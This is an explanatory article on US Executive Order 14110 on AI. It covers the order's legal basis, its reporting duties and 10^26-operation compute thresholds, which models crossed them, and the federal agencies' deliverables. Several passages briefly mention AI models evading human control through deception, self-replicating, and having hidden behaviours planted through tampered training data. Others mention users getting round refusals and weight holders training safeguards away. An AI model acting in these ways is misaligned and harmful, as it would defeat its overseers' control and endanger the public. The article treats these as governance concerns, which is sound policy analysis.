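# US Executive Order 14110 on AI, from issuance to revocation

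## What an executive order can do, and how this one came about

US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on 30 October 2023. It was the first US measure to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report to the federal government, and it gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks. Biden's successor, Donald Trump, revoked the order 448 days later, on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

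*Executive Order 14110* (2023) takes up 36 pages in the Federal Register. Biden opened it with eight principles: safe and secure AI, innovation and competition, support for workers, equity and civil rights, consumer protection, privacy and civil liberties, responsible use of AI by the government, and American leadership abroad. Most of the rest is instructions to agencies, with deadlines counted in days from the signing. The reporting duties for AI companies are all in section 4.2.

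### From ChatGPT to the signing

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, eleven months before Biden signed the order. Federal AI policy then consisted largely of documents that companies did not have to follow. The White House had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published a voluntary guide to managing AI risks in January 2023. Congress had also legislated on AI, but mainly to coordinate federal research, and the order's definition of "artificial intelligence" comes from that research law. No federal statute specifically set out what a company must do before training or releasing a powerful general-purpose model.

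Before the order, the White House sought voluntary commitments from AI companies. In May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet (Google's parent), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 21 July seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight voluntary commitments, and eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Adobe, joined in September. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company test new models for dangerous abilities before release, a practice known as red-teaming, and to share what they learned about risks with one another and with governments. They would protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would also give users a way to tell when a picture or recording came from AI, and publish a report on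 what each major new model could and could not do. Finally, they promised to research harms to society and to work on problems such as disease and climate change.

The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than those then on the market, which included OpenAI's GPT-4. The promises carried no penalties, and no inspector checked compliance, though the Federal Trade Commission might have acted against a company for deceiving consumers if it broke its public promises. The companies said the promises would last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

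When the White House announced the commitments, it said it was also drafting an executive order and would seek bipartisan legislation. Legislation was a long way off. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a series of closed-door forums on AI only in September 2023, and the House had no Speaker for three weeks that October. Biden justified acting by writing in the order that the "rapid speed at which AI capabilities are advancing" compelled the country to lead. At the signing he said that Congress still needed to act. Diplomacy probably influenced the date as well, since the British government opened the first international AI Safety Summit two days after the signing.

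An executive order can be ready in months because few people have to agree to it. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a guide for members of Congress, describes the usual process, which President Kennedy set in 1962. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's staff, collects comments on a draft from the agencies it affects, often in three or more rounds. Justice Department lawyers check that the draft is lawful, and the president signs it. Congress does not vote on the order, and the public has no right to comment.

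### Order, guidance, rule and statute

That speed comes with limits on what the document can do. Four kinds of legal instrument recur in the history of Order 14110, and they differ in whom they bind.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies; private parties only through a power that the Constitution or a statute already gives |
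| Guidance | An agency, with no duty to invite public comment | In general nobody outside government; OMB's guidance can direct other agencies |
| Final rule | An agency, under a power from Congress, normally after public comment | Everyone the rule covers |
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Everyone the law covers, the president included |

Congress often passes a law in broad terms and leaves an agency to fill in the details by making rules. The agency first publishes a proposed rule, which binds nobody, and usually gives the public at least 30 days to comment. It then answers the comments and publishes a final rule, which generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later. *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026), from Congress's research office, the Congressional Research Service, quotes a court ruling that a rule properly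 made under authority granted by Congress binds people and courts as firmly as a statute does.

The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them, but everyone accepts that the president may use them to direct the executive branch. That power was enough for most of Order 14110. For example, the president can tell the Department of Energy to build tools for testing AI models, as long as the law and the department's budget allow it. An order's reach is limited even within government. Biden left the independent regulatory agencies, which Congress has partly insulated from White House control, out of the order's definition of "agency" and only encouraged them to consider certain steps.

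The leading case on a president's power over private companies dates from 1952, when President Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills so that a strike would not stop production during the Korean War. The steel companies sued and won. The Supreme Court held that neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized the seizure, so Truman had in effect tried to make a law by himself. As Richards recounts, later courts have relied less on the majority opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts by their relation to Congress. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act. When Congress has been silent, he acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and his power is at its lowest when he goes against the will of Congress. Truman was in that last position because Congress had considered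 seizure as a way of settling labor disputes five years earlier and rejected it.

Biden therefore needed a statute that authorized him to demand anything of an AI developer. In section 4.2, he told the secretary of commerce to require reports from companies "in accordance with the Defense Production Act", rather than commanding the companies directly. Congress had given the president the authority, the president directed the secretary, and the secretary was to impose the duty on the companies. Biden controlled only the direction to the secretary, and the next president would have the same control over it. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* records that one labor policy changed direction by executive order in 1993, 2001 and 2009, each time within weeks of a new president taking office.

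### The powers Biden borrowed

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950 to help the Truman administration supply the Korean War. Three of its titles survive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Title I lets the president make companies put defense orders ahead of other orders. Title III provides loans, purchases and other funding to expand production. Title VII contains general provisions, including a power to obtain information from businesses. Presidents have interpreted "national defense" broadly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the first Trump administration and the Biden administration both used the Act against COVID-19, and Biden also used it for clean energy.

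Biden's order cited the Defense Production Act without naming a specific section. Section 705, headed *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, is the one that fits a reporting requirement. It lets the president obtain information from "any person", require reports and record-keeping, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony, as far as is "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added that this power extends to studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The addition matters for AI because it allows the government to survey an industry without first placing an order with it or suspecting anyone of an offense.

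The power comes with conditions. Someone with proper authority must first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry, and the government must make sure that no federal agency already holds adequate data. If a company marks its answers as confidential, officials may not publish them unless the president finds that withholding them would harm the national defense. An official who willfully leaks them faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, as does a company that willfully refuses to answer. The fine is trivial for a firm spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, but the prison term is more serious, as is a court's power to punish anyone who defies an order to comply with a subpoena.

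Section 705 lets the government require companies to provide information, but it does not let the government forbid a company to train a model, set a standard the model must meet, or delay its release. An order based on it could make developers disclose their safety tests but could not make them run any. In this respect, Biden's mandatory rules required less than the companies had voluntarily promised in July. Critics also disputed whether Congress had ever meant the Act for this purpose.

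Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then renewed it to 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), draft text for a stopgap spending law, moves the expiry to 11 December 2026. On 2 September, Trump signed a stopgap law that funds the government up to that date (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). In April 2026, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031. By its own wording, section 705 stays in force for two years after the rest of the Act expires, so a short lapse need not end the power to ask questions.

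The second statute Biden relied on was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the main legal basis for American sanctions. It gives a president broad authority over economic transactions once he has declared a national emergency (Casey and Rennack, *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, 2024). The emergency must involve an "unusual and extraordinary" threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad (Congressional Research Service, *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the National Emergencies Act, and Tariffs*, 2025). Because of this requirement, IEEPA was a poor basis for questioning American developers about their own models, though Biden could use it to find out which foreigners were training models on American machines.

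Biden extended an emergency that President Obama had declared in April 2015 over malicious hacking, instead of declaring a new one over AI. His letter to the Speaker on the day of the signing, which Congress printed as the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), records the extension. Under that emergency, he told the secretary of commerce to propose regulations for American cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet. They would have to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large AI model with abilities useful for hacking. The secretary had to require reports under the DPA within 90 days, but under IEEPA had only to publish a proposal in that time, and cloud companies would not have to report anything until a final rule followed.

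### Training compute

The order's duties cover "dual-use foundation models," which are, roughly, large and broadly applicable models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon. Because this definition depends on what a model can do, it is hard to apply before the model exists. Biden therefore added training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a measure that developers can work out in advance.

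Training consists of passing an enormous amount of text through a network of adjustable numbers, the parameters, and nudging those numbers after each batch so that the network predicts the text better. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition. Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is there because each token takes about two operations per parameter to pass through the network and about four more when the training program works out the corrections. Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 2 trillion tokens (2 × 10^12) takes about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. Training one with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26, the main threshold that Biden set.

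The same number can also be calculated from the hardware. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of a leading AI chip in 2023. If the chips achieve 40 percent of their top speed, the run comes to about 3 × 10^25 operations. Training compute is the total number of operations in a run, while a data center's capacity is the number it can perform per second. The order has a separate threshold for capacity.

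Biden gave no reason in the order for basing the threshold on compute, but the measure has several advantages for a regulator. Developers have to budget for compute before training starts, and can check how much they used afterwards against chip records and bills. Through 2023, models trained with more compute had generally been more capable. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also leaves out universities and small firms, so the order doesn't need a separate exemption for them.

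The government used the number of operations in a model's training as a stand-in for the model's abilities. Better training methods yield the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses more of the models it was meant to cover as methods improve. The count also leaves out any ability that a model gains later, when its users let it work longer on each problem. A specialized model can be dangerous at a much smaller size, which is presumably why Biden set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. He treated all these thresholds as provisional, and told the secretary of commerce to replace them with technical criteria and keep those up to date.

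## What AI developers had to report, and above which thresholds

Section 4.2(a) of the order gave the secretary of commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose two reporting duties. Companies working on the most capable AI models had to report on those models. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster, meaning linked machines in one data center, had to report its location and computing power. Section 4.2(b) set numerical thresholds for both duties.

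### Reports on models and clusters

The reporting duty applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential dual-use foundation model, so it could begin while a company was still preparing a large training run. Companies had to report "on an ongoing basis", but the White House did not say how often or in what form, or what would count as demonstrating intent.

Companies had to describe their current and planned training, along with the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected the integrity of the training process against "sophisticated threats". An intruder who tampers with training data or code can give a model a hidden behavior that ordinary tests never trigger, and protecting the finished model from theft does not prevent this.

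A separate item required companies to report who owned and who possessed the weights of any dual-use foundation model, and how they protected those weights from theft. Owner and possessor can differ, for instance when a developer keeps its weights on a cloud company's machines. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for its training, and can often remove its safeguards with a little extra training. The order set no minimum security standard, so a company with weak protections could comply by describing them.

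Companies also had to report the results of red-teaming. They had to say how each finished model performed in relevant tests based on guidance that NIST was to write by July 2024, and what they had done to make the model safer. Until that guidance appeared, the reports had to include the results of any tests a company had run in four areas:

- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
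- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop exploits, the code that takes advantage of them
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could replicate itself or spread, for example by copying its weights to other machines

Companies had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so a company that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons had no such results to report. Section 4.2 required no tests, licenses or approval before release, because section 705 covers only information. A developer could in principle report that its model gave novices real help with a pathogen and release the model the next day without breaching section 4.2.

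A duty of this kind might discourage testing, since a company can avoid an awkward report by not running the test. That was less likely in 2023 because fifteen companies had already promised the White House that they would test new models before release, and because officials would have learned something from a report that did not mention biological weapons. The reporting duty was therefore more useful for checking promises companies had already made than for overseeing a developer that had promised nothing. Companies also did not have to report accidents or misuse after release.

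Individuals and organizations of every kind had to report on clusters, whereas only companies had to report on models. A university that trained a very large model thus had no duty to report on the model, but it would have had to report its computing cluster if that was large enough. This duty depended on what the cluster could do, regardless of the owner's purpose.

### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

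"Dual-use" is a term from export control for goods with both civilian and military uses. Researchers at Stanford University coined "foundation model" in 2021 for a model that learns from broad data and that others can then adapt to many tasks. The White House combined the two terms and set five conditions. The model must:

- learn from broad data
- generally use self-supervision, which means learning by predicting missing parts of raw data, without examples that people have labeled
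- contain at least tens of billions of parameters
- be applicable across a wide range of contexts
- perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it does

The order gives three examples of such tasks. The first is substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets. The third is "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The first two involve a person misusing a model, while the danger in the third can come from the model's own behavior, even when nobody intends harm.

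A model could meet the definition even if it had safeguards against dangerous uses. Most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users regularly find wordings that get around a refusal, and people who hold the weights can train the refusals away. The definition therefore depended on what a model could do without its safeguards. The words "easily modified" also covered a model that lacked a dangerous ability at release but could acquire it with modest further work.

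The three examples in the definition do not match the four interim test areas. The test areas leave out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also leave out deception, although they include self-replication, a related worry because a model that copies itself elsewhere is harder to switch off. A company that had tested its model for help with nerve agents could argue that it didn't have to report those results until NIST's guidance called for them.

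### The interim thresholds

The order used three quantities of computing power to decide who had to report.

| What had to be reported | Interim threshold | Who had to report |
|---|---|---|
| General model | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training | Companies |
| Model trained primarily on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 integer or floating-point operations in training | Companies |
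| Computing cluster | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, in a single data center, with networking of over 100 gigabits per second | Companies, individuals and other organizations |

The secretary of commerce was supposed to replace these figures after consulting the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of national intelligence. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 but never finalized it, so the interim figures applied until the order was revoked.

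A cluster at the reporting threshold could train a model at the reporting threshold in roughly a month. The cluster's theoretical maximum is 10^20 operations per second, so 10^26 operations would take at least 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. At 40 percent of the maximum, the run takes about 29 days.

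Such a cluster needs 100,000 chips if each performs 10^15 operations per second. At a rental price of $3 per chip per hour, the 29-day run costs a little over $200 million.

Both thresholds were well above what OpenAI had used for GPT-4, the leading model when Biden signed the order. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis concluded from leaked data that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. An A100 performs at most about 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second, so the whole cluster could perform at most about 8 × 10^18, a thirteenth of the threshold for clusters. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold for models. The order therefore targeted the next generation of models, as the companies' voluntary commitments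 had.

A developer could cross one threshold without crossing the other. With 25,000 of the faster chips, a quarter of a reportable cluster, a company could perform 10^26 operations in about 116 days and would have to report the model but not the machines. A company that used a reportable cluster for thousands of small jobs would have to report only the cluster. The machines also had to be in a single data center, so two linked sites that each fell just short of the threshold would not have been reportable. The networking condition was probably there to distinguish training clusters, whose machines must exchange results constantly, from ordinary servers.

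The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. These models learn from protein or DNA sequences much as a language model learns from text, and some can propose new sequences. A hundred chips running at 40 percent of capacity can perform 10^23 operations in 29 days. This costs about $200,000 at $3 per chip-hour, which a start-up or a well-funded university laboratory could afford.

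### Which models crossed the thresholds

Companies rarely publish their training compute, so almost every figure is an outside estimate. Epoch AI multiplies a model's parameter count by the amount of training data if the developer has disclosed both, or the number of chips by training time if it knows those. For example, Meta reported that it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. When companies disclose less, Epoch estimates compute from a model's scores on standard tests. For models whose training compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

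Epoch's estimates for some of the largest models are as follows:

| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated training compute | Relative to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.38 |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 |
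| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 |

On these figures, no company released a general model above the 10^26-operation threshold while the order was in force. Gemini 1.0 Ultra came closest, at half the threshold. That gap is within the margin of error, because Epoch AI says even its most confident records are accurate only to within a factor of three, and its Gemini estimate is less precise than those. Epoch gives no figure for several models of late 2024, including OpenAI's o1, but nothing in the public record shows a general model above the threshold in those fifteen months.

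Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the first model above the order's compute threshold. xAI released it in February 2025, about four weeks after Trump revoked the order. But Musk had posted in early January that Grok-3 had finished pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw data, with ten times the compute of Grok-2. If that is right, xAI did most of the training while the order still applied, and the duty to report planned and ongoing training would have covered it.

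xAI trained Grok-3 in Memphis on a cluster that opened in 2024 with about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is almost exactly the size the order described, and it shows a flaw in the drafting. The order defines an operation as any mathematical operation or assignment on whole numbers or on floating-point numbers, the computer's version of decimals, without saying how many digits of precision those numbers must have. An H100 can perform about 0.99 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. At 16 bits, 100,000 chips fall 1 percent short of the threshold, and at 8 bits they exceed it by a factor of two. Developers were using both formats for training by 2024.

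Biological models had passed their lower threshold before Biden signed the order. In July 2023, researchers at the Chinese company BioMap and their colleagues described xTrimoPGLM, a protein model with 100 billion parameters that they trained on a trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, the training took 6 × 10^23 operations, six times the threshold. The clearest American case is ESM3, a model that can design new proteins, which the start-up EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024. Its developers' paper, *Simulating 500 Million Years of Evolution with a Language Model* (Hayes et al., 2024), reports that the largest version has 98 billion parameters and took 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train, more than ten times the biological threshold and about a hundredth of the general one. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a nonprofit laboratory in California, and Nvidia released Evo 2, a DNA model with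 40 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on about 9 trillion tokens, which took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations. Since the training took months, it must have begun while the order was in force.

By then, 10^23 operations was an ordinary amount of training compute for language models. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counted 127 models known to exceed it by October 2024, up from five in 2020, and most of them were language models. The order applied this threshold only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences and did not say what share of the data that meant. A general model whose training data also included a large amount of DNA fell under the higher threshold.

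The number of general models that have passed 10^26 since the revocation is uncertain. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 10 by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It extrapolated from trends in spending and chips, and its estimates for the start of 2027 ranged from about 10 in the low scenario to about 80 in the high one. Epoch's list of individual models, which stops around mid-2025, gives a figure above 10^26 for only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. Epoch labels the Claude figure speculative, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Some observers suggested that xAI might have completed a run of 10^27 operations, but Transformer calls that claim dubious and cites other estimates closer to 10^26.

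Meanwhile, the biggest developers had found other uses for their chips. OpenAI used less compute to pretrain GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, than it had used for GPT-4.5. Transformer gives two reasons. First, a pretraining run of 10^27 operations would have occupied at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of that year, when it also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. Second, companies had learned to get large gains from post-training, which is further training of a pretrained model on tasks such as mathematics and programming. For a time, this brought comparable improvements at a tiny fraction of the cost.

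Had the order's threshold of 10^26 operations survived unchanged, it would have missed several of the leading models of 2026. In December of that year, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, some with far fewer, and that these included models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, says the figure includes post-training. A reply to the post points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to be above 10^26.

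### The dispute over compute thresholds

Critics had predicted this problem while the order was in force. Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research laboratory, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often outperform much larger ones from a year or two before. Better data helps, as do techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to follow instructions or giving it access to software tools. These techniques can add a great deal of ability for very few operations. Hooker also objected that governments had chosen a threshold higher than the compute used to train any model then in use, without publishing the evidence for it. The threshold was in effect a forecast of where danger would begin, and people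 have a poor record of predicting what a model of a given size will be able to do.

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that pace, an ability that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order would have taken about 2.8 × 10^25 by the day of the revocation, and would take about 4 × 10^24 by December 2026. These figures are rough because the trend is based on how well models predict text, which is only loosely connected to how dangerous they are, but the direction is hardly in doubt. McCandlish also attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, and expected progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research.

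A count of training operations does not capture all the abilities of OpenAI's o1, first released in September 2024. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and its results improve when it has more time to reason. Customers can therefore get quite different levels of ability from the same weights, depending on how much they spend.

Even for training, the order did not specify which computation to count. Its threshold applied to a model "trained using a quantity of computing power" above a set amount, with no mention of post-training, abandoned runs, or the computation a larger model uses to produce training examples for a smaller one. This last practice, called distillation, lets a developer transfer some of the results of a very large run to a model whose own count stays low. The order also left unclear what a company had to do if it slightly adjusted a published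 model that someone else had trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. If the original training counted, a start-up with a handful of chips would have had a reportable model after making such an adjustment.

The order does not make clear whether the biological threshold applies to models outside its definition of a dual-use foundation model. Under that definition, a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, is trained on broad data and is useful in a wide range of contexts. A protein model can pass 10^23 operations without meeting any of those conditions. For example, the largest version of EvolutionaryScale's ESM C, announced in December 2024, has 6 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens of protein sequence, which took a little over 2 × 10^23 operations. If a model had to meet the definition as well as the threshold, ESM C was exempt, and so perhaps was every purely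 biological model. If the threshold applied on its own to "any model", the phrase used in section 4.2(b), EvolutionaryScale had to report. The second reading is more natural, because under the first the biological threshold would cover almost no models, but a company's lawyers could have defended either.

In the main defense of compute thresholds, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two AI governance researchers, accepted most of these criticisms. They argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then rely on better evidence, such as tests of what a model can do, to decide whether a developer must take precautions. Compute suits the first step because it can be measured in advance and because a company that evades the threshold by cutting its compute generally ends up with a weaker model.

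Crossing a threshold in Order 14110 triggered a reporting requirement but no restrictions, so a harmless model that crossed one meant only some paperwork for its developer. Hooker's criticism applies more strongly to a law that imposes heavy duties based on compute alone. The order also let the secretary of commerce change the thresholds, which addresses part of her complaint about fixed ones. She recommended adjusting thresholds as the technology changes and combining compute with other measures of risk.

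A filter can also fail by letting dangerous models through, and the defense is weaker here. Heim and Koessler's claim about evasion assumes that compute and ability rise together, which holds much better among models built with the same methods than between companies or years. Transformer notes that Grok 4, which xAI pretrained on more data than any other model to date, was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Over time, a fixed threshold covers more models that are no longer at the frontier, which is why Epoch AI warned that 10^26 might become hard to use as a regulatory line within a few years. It also misses new models that reach the frontier with less compute.

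Lowering the threshold reduces the second error but increases the first. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, a 2025 California law that uses the same figure. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, IT之家 reports. The European Union's AI Act already uses 10^25 to identify models with systemic risk. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models at or above that level and could not rule out another 22. McCandlish also said that regulators should look beyond the size of single training runs to what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. But developers can't test a model's abilities until it exists. To require its earliest reports, on training that had not yet begun, the order needed a measure that developers could calculate in advance, such as compute.

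## What federal agencies were told to do, and what they delivered

Besides setting reporting duties for companies, Biden gave federal agencies many tasks. *By the Numbers* (2023), an early analysis from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), counted 150 separate requirements. The main safety tasks were due between March and July 2024, and agencies produced something for each.

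| Task | Responsible body | Due | Delivered before the revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on agencies' own use of AI | OMB | 28 March 2024 | Memo M-24-10, 28 March 2024 |
| Report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Department of Homeland Security | 27 April 2024 | Report to the president, April 2024 |
| Framework for screening DNA orders | White House science office | 27 April 2024 | Framework, 29 April 2024 |
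| Guide to the risks of generative AI | NIST | 26 July 2024 | Final guide, 26 July 2024 |
| Guide to secure development | NIST | 26 July 2024 | Final guide, 26 July 2024 |
| Guidelines for red-teaming dual-use foundation models | NIST | 26 July 2024 | Drafts only, July 2024 and January 2025 |
| Tools for testing models | Department of Energy | 26 July 2024 | Tools in use by October 2024 |
| Report on open model weights | Commerce Department | 26 July 2024 | Report, 30 July 2024 |
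| Proposed national security memorandum | White House staff | 26 July 2024 | Final memorandum, 24 October 2024 |

### NIST's guidance for developers

All of NIST's guidance was voluntary. The agency issued the final versions of its guides to generative AI and secure development on the day of the July deadline, after taking public comments on drafts from April, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*.

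NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) adapts the agency's general AI risk guide of January 2023 to generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. It lists twelve risks and just over 200 actions that organizations can take against them. The risks include help with weapons and cyberattacks, invented facts, leaks of personal data, bias, copyright infringement and the environmental cost of computing. NIST included only risks for which it saw empirical evidence, and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. The list therefore has no category for models that evade human control by deception, one of the three dangers in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model.

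NIST's assessment of the risk that AI would aid biological weapons attacks was fairly reassuring. Recent studies had found that language models gave people planning an attack little more help than a search engine, and an attacker would still need expertise, materials and equipment. But the studies had tested models from 2023 or earlier, so the finding would soon be out of date. The agency was more wary of specialized design tools trained on scientific data.

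The secure-development guide deals mainly with tampering. NIST recommended that developers check their training data for bias and planted malicious examples before using it. It also released Dioptra, free software that measures how much various attacks degrade a model's performance.

NIST was furthest behind on the guidelines that mattered most for frontier models. Biden had asked for procedures for developers to red-team dual-use foundation models. The task went to the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a new unit within NIST, which published a first draft in July 2024. AISI's second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), sets seven objectives. A developer worried about biological weapons, for example, would work out who might misuse the model and how, and plan how to manage that risk. It would protect the weights from theft, measure how much the model helps with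 relevant tasks, and add safeguards before release. It would also watch for misuse after release and disclose how it had managed the risk.

Developers were to judge a model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and existing software. This is sensible, but it makes testing harder, because a tester needs to know how well a malicious person would do without the model. The institute acknowledged that an inexpensive test may suggest a danger that disappears under realistic conditions, and that few methods exist for checking whether safeguards would withstand a determined attacker. It also wrote that training compute and parameter counts have "limited precision" as guides to a model's abilities, although the order relied on both.

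The second draft came out on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the institute revised the draft in response to feedback from more than 70 experts and added long appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks. The comment period ran until 15 March. Since NIST never finalized the guidelines, the order's interim list of four test areas for company reports probably applied until the revocation.

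### Tests and safeguards against weapons

A private company has trouble testing whether its model helps people build nuclear weapons, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and its staff may not recognize a dangerous answer. The Department of Energy, whose National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the American nuclear arsenal, has people who would recognize one.

Biden gave the Department of Energy 270 days to plan a set of AI evaluation tools and testbeds, which are facilities for running controlled tests. The tools had to cover nuclear, biological and chemical threats, as well as threats to infrastructure and energy supply. They also had to account for "near-term extrapolations" of AI capabilities, so that they would not be outdated by the time they were ready. By October 2024 the department had used the tools to test models for nuclear risks.

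Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) describes one such effort. NNSA specialists had been red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024 in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. After a year of red-teaming, Anthropic and the NNSA began to build safeguards together. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators for distinguishing worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power or medicine, and Anthropic used it to build a filter. Anthropic took part voluntarily, and the order gave the Energy Department no power to make other developers take part.

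The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to assess whether AI could help people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to recommend how to oversee the models involved. It sent its report to the president in April 2024, published selected findings at the end of that month and released the full text in June. The department concluded that AI could lower the barriers to an attack for people at every skill level. It also warned that US rules on biological and chemical security had known gaps, and that wider use of AI could make both deliberate and accidental harm from research more likely. Its recommendations relied mostly on cooperation with industry and shared guidelines.

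One of those gaps was that American law did not require suppliers of synthetic DNA to check their orders. Researchers can send a genetic sequence to one of these companies and receive the physical molecule by mail. Someone who used an AI model to help design a dangerous pathogen would still have to get the DNA made, so the suppliers are a good place to stop an attack.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published a screening framework on 29 April 2024. Suppliers that follow it compare each order with known sequences of concern, check that the customer has a legitimate use for anything suspicious, report worrying orders to the authorities and keep records. At first they had to screen stretches of 200 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), and the minimum was due to drop to 50 in October 2026. The shorter length makes it harder to evade screening by ordering a gene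 in small pieces.

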